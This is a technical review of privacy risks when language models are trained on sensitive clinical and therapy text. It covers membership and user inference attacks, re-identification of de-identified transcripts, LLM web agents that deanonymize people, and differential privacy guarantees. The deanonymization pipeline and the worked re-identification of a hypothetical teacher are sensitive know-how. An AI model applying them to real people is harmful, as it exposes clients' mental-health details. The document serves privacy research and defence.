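In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) score a text using only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable token differs from the actual token. At each of these positions, they subtract the pretrained model's log-probability for the actual token from the fine-tuned model's. The score is $P/N$, where $P$ is the sum of the increases and $N$ is the sum of the sizes of the decreases.

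A training step raises the model's raw score for the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "Daniel" a probability of 0.02, $1-p$ is 0.98. If it gives "old" a probability of 0.95 after "she is 34 years", $1-p$ is only 0.05. Training on a text therefore raises the scores most for tokens the model predicted badly, though "Daniel" may still not be its first choice afterwards.

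Ilić and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 member texts and 10,000 non-member texts, each 128 tokens long. Against GPT-2 fully fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. Against Llama-2 fine-tuned on news articles with LoRA, the figures were 46.7% and 15.8%. The researchers attacked the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, so the usual form of early stopping did not prevent these leaks.

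They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same news dataset, XSum:

| Model | Members found, full fine-tuning | Members found, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

All these figures are at a false positive rate of 1%. They are strong evidence that LoRA leaks less, which agrees with the research on memorisation, but its advantage shrinks as models get larger. Ilić and colleagues also tried only one LoRA configuration.

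For the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the attack still found 98.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even if only one candidate text in a hundred were a member, a flagged text would have about a 91% probability of being one, so a low base rate protects people much less from an attack this strong than from a weak one.

#### Short windows

Averages can also mislead because fine-tuning teaches a model the vocabulary of a field. A model trained on counselling sessions will assign higher probability to words like "coping" and "boundaries" in any session, including ones it was not trained on. Its improvement on a few such words can outweigh the small differences caused by training on a particular text.

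In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by comparing the two models on short runs of tokens, called windows. The score is the proportion of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, averaged over several window sizes. A large difference in one window counts no more than a small one. Across eleven datasets, the attack's mean AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

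#### Results on medical text

An attack's success depends heavily on the dataset, even within medicine. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), at a false positive rate of 1%, the plain loss attack on one Llama model identified 4.2% of members in one health dataset and 26.6% in another.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. Its developers trained it on de-identified data from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of such records. Nemecek and colleagues tested the loss attack on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 from the evaluation data. The attack had an AUC of 0.539. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 1.46% of the training pairs, hardly more than the 1%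 that guessing would find.

A further test used questions and answers reworded by ChatGPT, since a real attacker would rarely have the exact text. The results were almost the same, with an AUC of 0.540 and 1.59% of members found. Rewording evidently did not remove the signal, which was already very weak.

These results are weak evidence that clinical models are safe, because Nemecek and colleagues tried no attack with a reference model. In one test on Llama-2 with LoRA, Ilić and colleagues got similarly poor results from the plain loss attack, which had an AUC of 0.579 and found 1.9% of members. Their own attack reached 0.840 and 17.6% on the same model and texts. A stronger attack might also do better on Llemr, or Llemr might reveal little about which records it was trained on.

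### Classifiers that detect distress

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied whether a classifier's limited output is enough to protect the people in its training data. They fine-tuned four language models, with one to twelve billion weights, to label prompts and conversations as safe or unsafe. In one dataset, "unsafe" meant that the user was in distress. The unsafe examples came from therapy transcripts and from emotional-support chats written by crowd workers, while the safe ones were ordinary chatbot conversations.

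The attacker submits a conversation to the target classifier and sees the probability it gives each label. He then compares the log-probability of the true label with the one a reference classifier gives, as in the attacks on text models. Because he tests the text together with its label, a correct result can reveal that the developer had labelled the conversation "distress".

The new step is selecting candidates with a third classifier. The attacker trains it on separate data and keeps only the conversations for which it gives the true label the lowest probability. Suppose a user writes, "haha no I'm fine, just tired of all of it." A classifier not trained on this message might give "distress" a probability of 0.3. If the target gives it 0.95, memorisation is a likely explanation. With "I can't stop crying and I need help", every classifier would give "distress" a high probability, so the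 attacker would learn nothing from a high probability in the target.

Selecting hard examples raised the AUC in nearly all the comparisons that Hughes and colleagues describe, and the AUC exceeded 0.75 for the distress conversations. This selection also narrowed LoRA's advantage. LoRA had seemed to protect the unsafe examples when the attack covered all candidates, but some of the hard ones were still detectable.

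The attack was repeated on a depression classifier trained on 2,000 Reddit posts, half from a forum about depression and half from forums about ADHD, autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress. The reference attack had AUCs of 0.606 and 0.652 on two Llama models without selection, and 0.867 on both with selection.

The 0.867 figure comes from a very small sample. An appendix reports 20 selected posts per label. If this means 40 members and 40 non-members, the margin of error is about ±0.08. The paper also reports results at a 1% false positive rate, but a sample this small is too coarse for that, because one false positive among 40 non-members is already a rate of 2.5%.

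#### A reference model that trained on the non-members

The design has a more serious problem. Hughes and colleagues trained classifiers A and B on different sets of examples. When they attacked A, they used B as the reference and took the non-members from B's training set.

The attacker scores each example by subtracting classifier B's log-probability for its label from classifier A's. If training on an example raises that log-probability by $m$, members' scores rise by $m$ because A trained on them, and non-members' scores fall by $m$ because B trained on them, which leaves the two groups $2m$ apart. In a real attack, neither classifier would normally have seen the non-members' messages, so their scores would stay near zero, only $m$ below the members' scores.

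To get a sense of how much this could matter, assume that the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. If the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving $d$ would lower an AUC of 0.867 to about 0.71, and 0.652 to about 0.58. Real scores will not follow this model exactly, but the correction could be large. Selecting hard examples probably adds to the inflation as well, because B should also memorise its own hard examples most strongly.

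Hughes and colleagues could easily have run a fair test in the depression experiment, because they had set aside another 2,000 posts that neither classifier trained on. Their plain loss attack avoids the problem because it uses no reference model, and its AUCs were only 0.510 and 0.511. But that attack is generally weak, so the true AUCs could lie anywhere between those figures and the published ones. The attacks by Ran, Ilić and Chen and their colleagues avoid this flaw when they use the original pretrained model as the reference, because that model was not fine-tuned on either group.

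#### The 19% figure

The paper's abstract states that an attacker can recover 19% of the conversations flagged for distress at a false positive rate of 5%, and presents this as a result of the new method. The figure appears to have been measured without selecting hard examples, since the only matching number in the appendix is 18.9%, for a three-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, in a table of results without selection.

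If that is the source, the 19% figure is for the ordinary reference attack on the whole pool of candidates. It is the highest of eight results for the distress data, which range from 6.7% to 18.9%. According to the abstract, 19% is 3.5 times what existing methods achieve. This implies about 5.4% for those methods, which is roughly the rate expected from guessing at this setting.

Hughes and colleagues also wrongly describe a 5% false positive rate as meaning that 5% of flagged candidates are false alarms. At a true positive rate of 19%, about 21% of flagged candidates would be false alarms even if half of all candidates were members.

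The test favours the attacker, so the 19% figure probably overestimates what an attacker could do. The finding that hard examples leak more is better supported because it appeared across several models and datasets, but the test's bias also makes the size of this effect uncertain.

#### Duplication, rewording and noise

Few conversations in a typical dataset involve a crisis, so a developer may copy them to give the classifier more examples. Hughes and colleagues found that this makes the attack stronger. Doubling the examples by exact copying raised the attack's average AUC on hard examples by 0.11, and quadrupling them raised it by 0.14, with a maximum of 0.955.

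Rewording the examples with another language model had the opposite effect. The AUC fell by 0.08 with twice the examples and by 0.10 with four times as many, and the classifier was still more accurate than without the extra data. This fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorisation depends mostly on shared wording. The flaw in the test may exaggerate these changes, because the test counts memorisation by both classifiers, but it should not reverse their direction.

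A developer cannot simply remove the most vulnerable conversations, because hard examples did not stand out from the rest in the numerical representations the researchers examined.

The operator can, however, add random noise to the classifier's scores before returning them. Small amounts lowered the attack AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. A larger amount cut the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 for the smallest model. But if the operator draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same text 50 times and average the answers, which makes the noise about seven times smaller. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit repeated queries or return the same noisy answer each time. Returning only the label would reveal even less to the attacker.

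### From one text to one person

All these attacks test whether the model was trained on one particular text, but an attacker may have none of the transcripts of the teacher's 40 sessions. User inference instead tests whether the model was trained on any of her data, and the attacker can use other texts she wrote.

Kandpal and colleagues take $m$ texts by one person, measure how much more probable each text is under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model, and average the results.

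$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_{\theta}(x^{(i)})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

None of these texts has to be in the training data, because people repeat themselves. A model trained on many of the teacher's messages should also become better at predicting her other messages, which share the same names, worries and turns of phrase.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-Neo with 125 million weights, on three datasets. They kept 10% of each user's texts out of training and gave them to the attacker. The attack's AUC was 0.88 for senders of emails at the energy company Enron, 0.66 for news websites (treated as users), and 0.56 for Reddit users.

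Two quantities largely explain these differences. One is $\alpha_u$, the share of the training data that comes from user $u$. The other is how far her texts differ from everyone else's. Kandpal and colleagues prove that, for idealised models, the expected value $\bar{T}$ of the score lies between two bounds:

$$\log \alpha_u + \mathrm{KL}(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u}) < \bar{T} \le \alpha_u\, \chi^2(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u})$$

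Here $D_u$ is the distribution of her texts and $D_{-u}$ is the distribution of everyone else's. KL and $\chi^2$ are standard measures of how much two distributions differ. If she contributes a tiny share of the texts and writes like everyone else, the upper bound is close to zero and the attack has almost nothing to detect.

The Enron data came from only 136 people, whose emails contained names and signatures, while the Reddit data came from 5,194 people. A small therapy practice's data is probably closer to the Enron data in both respects, since it would cover a few hundred clients at most, each with a distinct life story.

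#### How much more texts help

In theory, pooling can turn a weak signal into a strong one. If the errors in the scores were independent, averaging the scores of $m$ texts would multiply the distance $d$ between members and non-members by $\sqrt{m}$. A single article from the news websites gave an AUC of 0.62, so 50 articles should then give about 0.98 under the normal model above.

The actual figure was 0.68. Articles from one website share topics and style, so their errors are similar and do not cancel out. The same presumably applies to a client who talks about her brother's arrest in 30 of 40 sessions. More of her texts would help an attacker, but much less than square-root scaling predicts. The attacker may not need many, though, since a single email gave an AUC of 0.73 on the Enron data.

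A long history in the training data matters more. To measure this, Kandpal and colleagues created artificial users by inserting a fixed phrase into all of a real user's texts. With 100 news articles per artificial user in the training data, the attack's AUC was 0.77. With five, it was close to chance. On Reddit, a repeated phrase of only ten tokens raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Repetition in session transcripts could have a similar effect, for example if a client opens every session with the same complaint or a brother's full name appears in every transcript.

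These results may not fully carry over to therapy data. In the experiments, the attacker's texts came from the same source as the training texts, such as other emails from the same account. An attacker in the therapy case could be, for example, a suspicious husband who has his wife's text messages, which may not sound much like what she tells her therapist. If the model was trained on the therapist's notes, the writing style is the therapist's, so the attack might identify the therapist more easily than the client.

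An attack with an AUC of 0.88 can still identify few people with confidence. The Enron attack found only 4.4% of users at a false positive rate of 1%, and 27.9% at 5%.

#### Limiting what one person contributes

Most common precautions did little against user inference. On the news data, the attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training, long before a developer would normally stop. Removing exact duplicates lowered the AUC from 0.657 to 0.591. Gradient clipping, which limits how far one text or batch can move the weights, had no effect because the texts of the most exposed users did not produce unusually large gradients. Differential privacy caps the attack's AUC, but only for the unit it protects.

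Limiting the number of texts per person worked best, as the results for the artificial users with five articles show. But Kandpal and colleagues consider it practical only for developers with plenty of data and many users. A clinic that applied the same five-text limit to the teacher would have to leave out 35 of her 40 sessions.

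## Re-identifying people in de-identified transcripts and behavioural records

De-identification means removing or replacing names, dates and other identifiers in a record. It is often the first protection a clinic applies before sharing notes or training a model on them. To re-identify the person, an attacker needs only the record and another source that names them.

### Finding and replacing identifiers

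De-identification software starts by searching the text for identifiers. Some tools use dictionaries of names and patterns such as the format of a telephone number. Others use models trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. A clinic can also give the software each patient's name from their file to search for. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, report that a London mental health trust does this and finds 98% of identifiers. The method is less useful for the names of relatives, which may not appear in any field of the patient's file.

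Software that detects 98% of name mentions can still leave a name in a transcript. If a client says "Daniel" 30 times and the software has an independent 2% chance of missing each mention, the probability that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. Real errors tend to cluster. Software that recognises "Daniel" once will usually recognise it again, but it may miss a family nickname every time.

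Detection rates also drop on unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a different set of nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97%. According to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), tools that find well over 90% of identifiers in familiar notes often do worse at another institution or in another specialty. A therapy practice therefore can't rely on a score from hospital notes and should test the software on its own transcripts.

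When the software finds an identifier, it can delete it, make it less precise or replace it. "34" might become "30 to 39", or a false age close to the real one. "Daniel" might become "[NAME]" or "Martin". Invented names have an advantage over blanks because a reader cannot easily tell a real name that the software missed from the false ones around it. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which even clinicians could hardly pick out the real identifiers.

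A patient may still be easy to identify even when a model detects a high share of the identifiers in their record. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* notes that the remaining risk also depends on what stays in the text and how unusual it is.

### The two HIPAA routes

Once a US clinic has de-identified its records to the standard in HIPAA, the country's main health privacy law, the law's Privacy Rule no longer restricts how the clinic uses or shares them. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, describes two ways to meet the standard.

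Under Safe Harbor, the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
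- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The rule covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as her own, so Daniel's name must be removed, but the therapist's name may stay.

Safe Harbor works against the simplest linkage attack, which matches a few columns of a table against a public register. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code uniquely identify more than half of US residents. With only year of birth, sex and three ZIP digits, the estimate falls to about 0.04%.

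Safe Harbor addresses indirect clues in free text partly by also requiring that the clinic have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient described as a former president of the state university, which a clinic must remove if it knows the description is there. But general awareness of re-identification research does not count as actual knowledge, and a clinic that runs software over 10,000 transcripts may never read the revealing line.

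Under the other route, expert determination, a qualified expert must conclude and document that the expected recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, even by combining the records with other available information. HHS sets no numerical limit. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval, because technology and public information change.

An expert could spot the university president and remove him. In a table, she could also count how many people share each combination of details. Ford and colleagues argue that no one can quantify the risk this way for free text, because each document reveals a different and unknown set of facts. The more careful route therefore depends heavily on judgement for therapy transcripts.

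UK and EU law is stricter about de-identified records. Ford and colleagues explain that it generally still treats them as personal data, and stops applying only if identification is unlikely by any means someone could reasonably be expected to use.

### A transcript without names

Suppose the island teacher's transcript contains this passage after de-identification:

> "Everyone at school knows. My brother [NAME] set fire to the boatyard in 2025 and it was in the paper. There are only six of us teaching there, and I have his boss's twins in my class. Mum still opens the bakery by the ferry every morning. My husband thinks I'm coping."

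The passage has no name, town or exact date, but a stranger could search for news of a boatyard fire in 2025 that led to an arrest. An article might give Daniel's full name and the island. The school's website would list six teachers, and an old article about the family bakery might show which of them is his sister. The stranger would then know who is having panic attacks and what she has kept from her husband.

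HHS lists three requirements for such a linkage: details that distinguish the person, a source that names her, and a way to connect the two. Safe Harbor mostly removes details that appear in official registers, but here a newspaper names the person, and a fire connects the newspaper's report to her record.

Together, these facts can identify someone even if none of them is rare. Thousands of women teach in primary schools and thousands have a brother who has been arrested, but few belong to both groups, and a single island may have only one such woman. Researchers call the number of people who share a combination of details $k$, so a unique combination has $k = 1$.

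*K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly $k$ falls. The researchers simulated doctors who describe a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time and never mention any of the 18 identifiers. The 11 details included age by decade, sex, marital status, main diagnosis and main medicine. They compared 5,000 synthetic patients with a synthetic population of 133,262.

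With only age by decade known, a typical patient was in a group of about 13,700 people. After the last detail, 79.9% of patients were in groups of fewer than five, and 64.6% were unique. Half the patients were in a group that small by the seventh detail, or by the fourth if the doctor started with the rarest details.

These figures apply to a population the size of a small city, and many more people would share each combination across a whole country. An attacker would also need a database with all these details and names. But the simulation used only coded facts, and a boatyard fire distinguishes a person far better than a common diagnosis does.

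How often such details occur depends on the kind of record. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) searched about 89,000 Scottish hospital discharge summaries and found that indirect identifiers were rare and highly dependent on context. Therapy transcripts probably contain many more, because a patient may spend weeks discussing a brother who would rarely be mentioned in a discharge summary.

In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) argue that psychiatric histories need rewriting as well as masking. Their software turns a history into a network of symptoms, treatments, events and dates. It then changes the patient's circumstances, keeping the order of events and the links between them, and writes a new history. For example, a fire at a boatyard might become a burglary at a garage, with the patient's panic attacks still starting soon afterwards.

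The structure is meant to protect the clinical meaning. Lim and Kim warn that freer rewriting can turn a delusion of persecution into one of grandeur, which could change the diagnosis. In tests on 90 published teaching cases, their rewritten histories were less similar to the originals than those a language model produced without the network. But similarity is only an indirect measure of risk, because a rewritten history could still keep the one fact that an attacker recognises.

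### Behavioural traces

A long record of behaviour can single a person out even if it contains no narrative. De Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, uniquely identified 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

A simple calculation shows why so few points suffice. Suppose a dataset covers $N$ people, and a fraction $p_i$ of them were at the place and time of point $i$. If the points were independent, the expected number of other people who match all $m$ points would be

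$$E = (N-1)\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

If one in 100 of a million people were present at each point, about one other person would match three points, and on average only 0.01 would match four. Real points are less independent because colleagues and families move together. The teacher is with five other teachers in the mornings and with her husband at night. But she may still be the only person who took a ferry on Thursday and then spent an hour in the therapist's street.

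Because a unique trace does not by itself reveal a name, an attacker has to know four places the teacher visited and when. Her husband might know this, and a stranger might learn it from dated photographs. The attacker can then find her trace in the dataset and see everything else it records, including where she was on all the other days.

Safe Harbor would remove most of this information from a clinic's records, since it bans exact dates and small geographic areas. It would remove less from a log of sleep and steps that counts weeks from the start of treatment. One week's figures could match many people, but a sequence of 50 weeks is very likely unique. To identify the teacher from it, an attacker would need some of the same measurements from another source, which would be hard to obtain unless the teacher shared them, for instance with friends on a fitness app.

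Some body signals are easier to match because they stay similar between recordings. *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* tested whether a neural network could use one heart trace from a known person to find their other trace in an anonymous dataset. It succeeded 96.3% of the time among 100 traces, 87.5% among 1,000 and 40% among 20,000, compared with 0.005% for guessing among 20,000. A mental-health study with heart traces from a few hundred volunteers would be small enough for this to work well. Sleep, mood and typing change with a person's health, so they may be harder to match over time, but these results don't provide a direct estimate of how often such matches would succeed.

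### Language models that search for people

The stranger who found the teacher through the boatyard fire had to read closely, think of good searches and compare the results. The effort this took used to protect most people, because few were worth an investigator's time. Language models with web search can now do the same work for a few dollars.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. The users had all linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

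The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after redacting some details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers had no answer key and judged the matches by hand. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier matched six of 24 interviews from the same collection to specific published works.

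#### Matching two sets of profiles

Web agents make it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate system that matches people between two fixed collections in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model summarises what each person's writing reveals, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. Search: software turns the summaries into numerical representations and finds the most similar profiles.
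3. Reason: a language model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct. At that setting, the system found 45.1% of the people. A classical method, which compares fixed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since extraction and search alone found 4.4%.

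Longer records made matching much easier. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to rejoin them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Similarly, 40 transcripts from one client would give an attacker far more to match than a single transcript would, so a clinic that assesses each transcript separately will underestimate the risk of releasing the set.

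#### Who is easy to find

These success rates probably overstate the risk to an average person. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and may write more openly about work than an anonymous user would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should generalise better than the share of people identified, because a cautious attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is weak.

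The re-identification rate depends heavily on which interviews are examined. The rate of nine in 33, or 27%, comes from interviews chosen because the scientists talked about past research, which scientists usually publish under their own names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people in other jobs, and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since they could confirm only the matches they found.

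Therapy clients may be even harder to find online, because the agent needs facts that appear both in the transcript and on the web. A scientist's interview describes work that is also described in a paper, but a client talks about a marriage or a fear of crowds, and usually no public page contains the same facts. The exceptions are clients whose troubles made the news, who have public jobs, or who have posted about the same events themselves.

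Removing names does little to protect people who have a public presence. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from the web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best models identified 47 to 48% of them. When the researchers masked the named entities in a sample of the identified transcripts, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

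A lack of public traces does not protect a client from people who already know her, such as the headmaster. If he had a large set of transcripts, a language model could help him find hers by comparing each one with what he knows about her.

### A test on hospital notes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested de-identification on 222,949 medical notes about 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used tool. They argue that a note's medical content is itself connected to who the patient is, and that this connection remains after the date of birth and ZIP code are removed. For example, a pregnancy reveals the patient's sex, and a love of dressage suggests wealth.

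The researchers trained a small language model, with 110 million weights, to predict six facts from the de-identified notes: sex, borough, the income level of the area, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. It predicted all six better than chance, and sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. For borough, the AUC was 0.784 from de-identified notes and 0.828 from the originals, so de-identification had removed little of the geographical signal. Predicting borough from the diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.586. However, knowing someone's borough is not enough to identify them, because each New York borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more.

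To estimate that further step, Jiang and colleagues looked up everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and assumed that the attacker would pick one of them at random. The probability of success is then

$$P_{\text{re-id}} = P_G \times \frac{1}{|\Omega|}$$

where $P_G$ is the probability that the true patient is in the matching group and $|\Omega|$ is the number of people in it. A 17% chance of having the right group of 50 people, for example, gives 0.34%. That was also the highest risk they found, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guesses the most common values.

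The 0.34% is a calculated probability, and nobody used the method to identify actual patients. The calculation assumes that the attacker has the full patient database, including when each note was written. Such an attacker would already know who the hospital's patients are but could still learn what their notes contain.

The 0.34% risk cannot simply be applied to a larger population, because more people would then share the same six facts. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply it to the 278 million people who live in US cities and conclude that accepting this risk would mean exposing more than 800,000 of them. The six facts have only 5,760 possible combinations, so an average of about 48,000 city residents would share each one. Even if an attacker predicted all six facts perfectly for every resident, picking at random among the matches for each would correctly identify at most 5,760 people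 in total. The larger figure would make sense only if the attacker had a separate patient list for each hospital, each about as short as the test's list of some 17,000 patients.

The experiment could also understate the risk to particular patients. It reduces each note to six broad facts, so an attacker who used this method on the teacher's file would discard the boatyard fire. Jiang and colleagues expect a stronger model with web search to do better. Results from Lermen and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues support this for people with a public presence, but neither team tested medical notes.

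### The case for sharing de-identified text

Ford and colleagues make the strongest case for using de-identified notes in research. Their review addresses the same worry as *Paradox of De-identification*, which came out a year later. They conclude that the risk is very low if the text also stays in a secure data environment, a computer system where approved researchers work on the records without taking them away. The operator can block other datasets from coming in and check results before they leave. The review's author affiliations include Akrivia Health, a company that provides such services.

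One estimate of the re-identification risk multiplies the probabilities that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it among the invented identifiers, and that the attacker can get access to the text. The first is roughly 1 to 3% with the best tools, and the estimate puts the other two near zero.

This calculation covers only missed identifiers. Ford and colleagues also describe identification through unusual events, such as a release from prison on a particular date, which the formula omits. The teacher could be identified this way even if every name were removed. The scheme restricts access, which helps protect her against both routes. A web agent cannot search for a boatyard fire from a system with no connection to the web, but a researcher from the island could still recognise her.

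They also point to how few attacks have been documented so far. A review of re-identification attacks found only six on health data, none of which involved clinical text. Only one of the six targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of records. *Global healthcare fairness*, which argues for more data sharing, also found few public reports of people re-identified from health data.

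This is reasonable evidence that such attacks were rare when they took skilled work, but it is weaker evidence about the present, when an attempt costs a few dollars. Successful attacks may also go unreported, because an insurer or a suspicious husband who identified a record would have little reason to tell anyone.

### Training on de-identified text

If a developer fine-tunes a model on transcripts inside a secure environment, releasing the model may also release passages from the transcripts, because its weights can retain them. The environment's operator cannot find these passages by reading the weights, as they could check a table of averages before release.

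De-identifying the transcripts first makes some leaks much less harmful. Prompts made up of a patient's name, birth date and appointment details, which extracted so much from Ronaghi and colleagues' model, should become far less effective. A model also reveals less by reproducing a passage about "[NAME]" than one that names Daniel.

The names that remain after de-identification may be the ones a model is most likely to memorise. Detection software tends to miss unusual names and private nicknames, and models have to memorise details they cannot predict. A developer who removes 98% of identifiers may therefore reduce the number of names a model can reproduce by less than 98%.

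De-identification also does little to stop a model from memorising the rest of the text. Deleting a few names leaves nearly everything else unchanged, including the mentions of the boatyard, the twins and the bakery. If the model reproduces that passage, a reader can re-identify the teacher from it just as they could from the transcript. The headmaster who found her printed message can also still use membership inference to test whether a model was trained on it, because a missing name changes only a small part of the text he compares.

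A developer who wants to limit how much a model retains from any one client needs a method that changes the training process. De-identified transcripts can still have this person-level protection, because HIPAA allows a clinic to give each patient a code, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the clinic does not share the key. The teacher's 40 transcripts can then all carry the same random number and no name.

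## What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a training procedure's output can depend on any one unit of data. The developer trains on the real transcripts, but limits how much each one can change the model's weights and adds random noise. A mathematical proof guarantees this protection even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas defences such as dropout and early stopping have been shown to work only against the attacks researchers have tried.

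### The definition

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them includes the teacher's transcript. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. In the form that Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use, a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

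$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one transcript can therefore make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of completing "her brother" with "Daniel" if the teacher's transcript is not in the training data. Including the transcript can raise that chance to at most about 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is nearly 3,000, so the definition allows the completion to become almost certain.

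The allowance $\delta$ must be very small. A procedure that published each client's whole file with probability $\delta$, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 clients and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it would publish one file on average. The noise in DP training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. Developers still choose a $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of people, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

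The same paper describes post-processing, the property that no computation on a DP output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The bound still holds if an attacker downloads the weights, queries them a million times and compares them with the original model.

### What ε allows an attacker

A membership inference attack flags a text or does not. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attack flags the teacher's transcript. The definition then ties the true positive rate (TPR) to the false positive rate (FPR):

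$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta, \qquad 1-\mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + \delta$$

The second inequality applies the definition to the models for which the attack stays silent. If $\delta$ is close to zero, the best possible curve of TPR against FPR consists of two straight lines that meet where the FPR is $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The area under them is the highest AUC that any attack can reach:

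$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The definition also limits how much an attacker can learn about one person. Access to the model can multiply the attacker's odds that the person's data was in the training set by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The last column of the table applies this limit to an attacker who initially puts the probability at 1%.

| ε | Highest possible attack AUC | Most members found at 5% false positives | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
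|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 36.9% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 98.3% | 35.5% |
| 8 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% | 96.8% |

The attack by Ilić and colleagues found 99.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate in a fully fine-tuned Llama-2. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would have limited any attack to 2.7% at the same false positive rate, but ε = 8 would have allowed their result.

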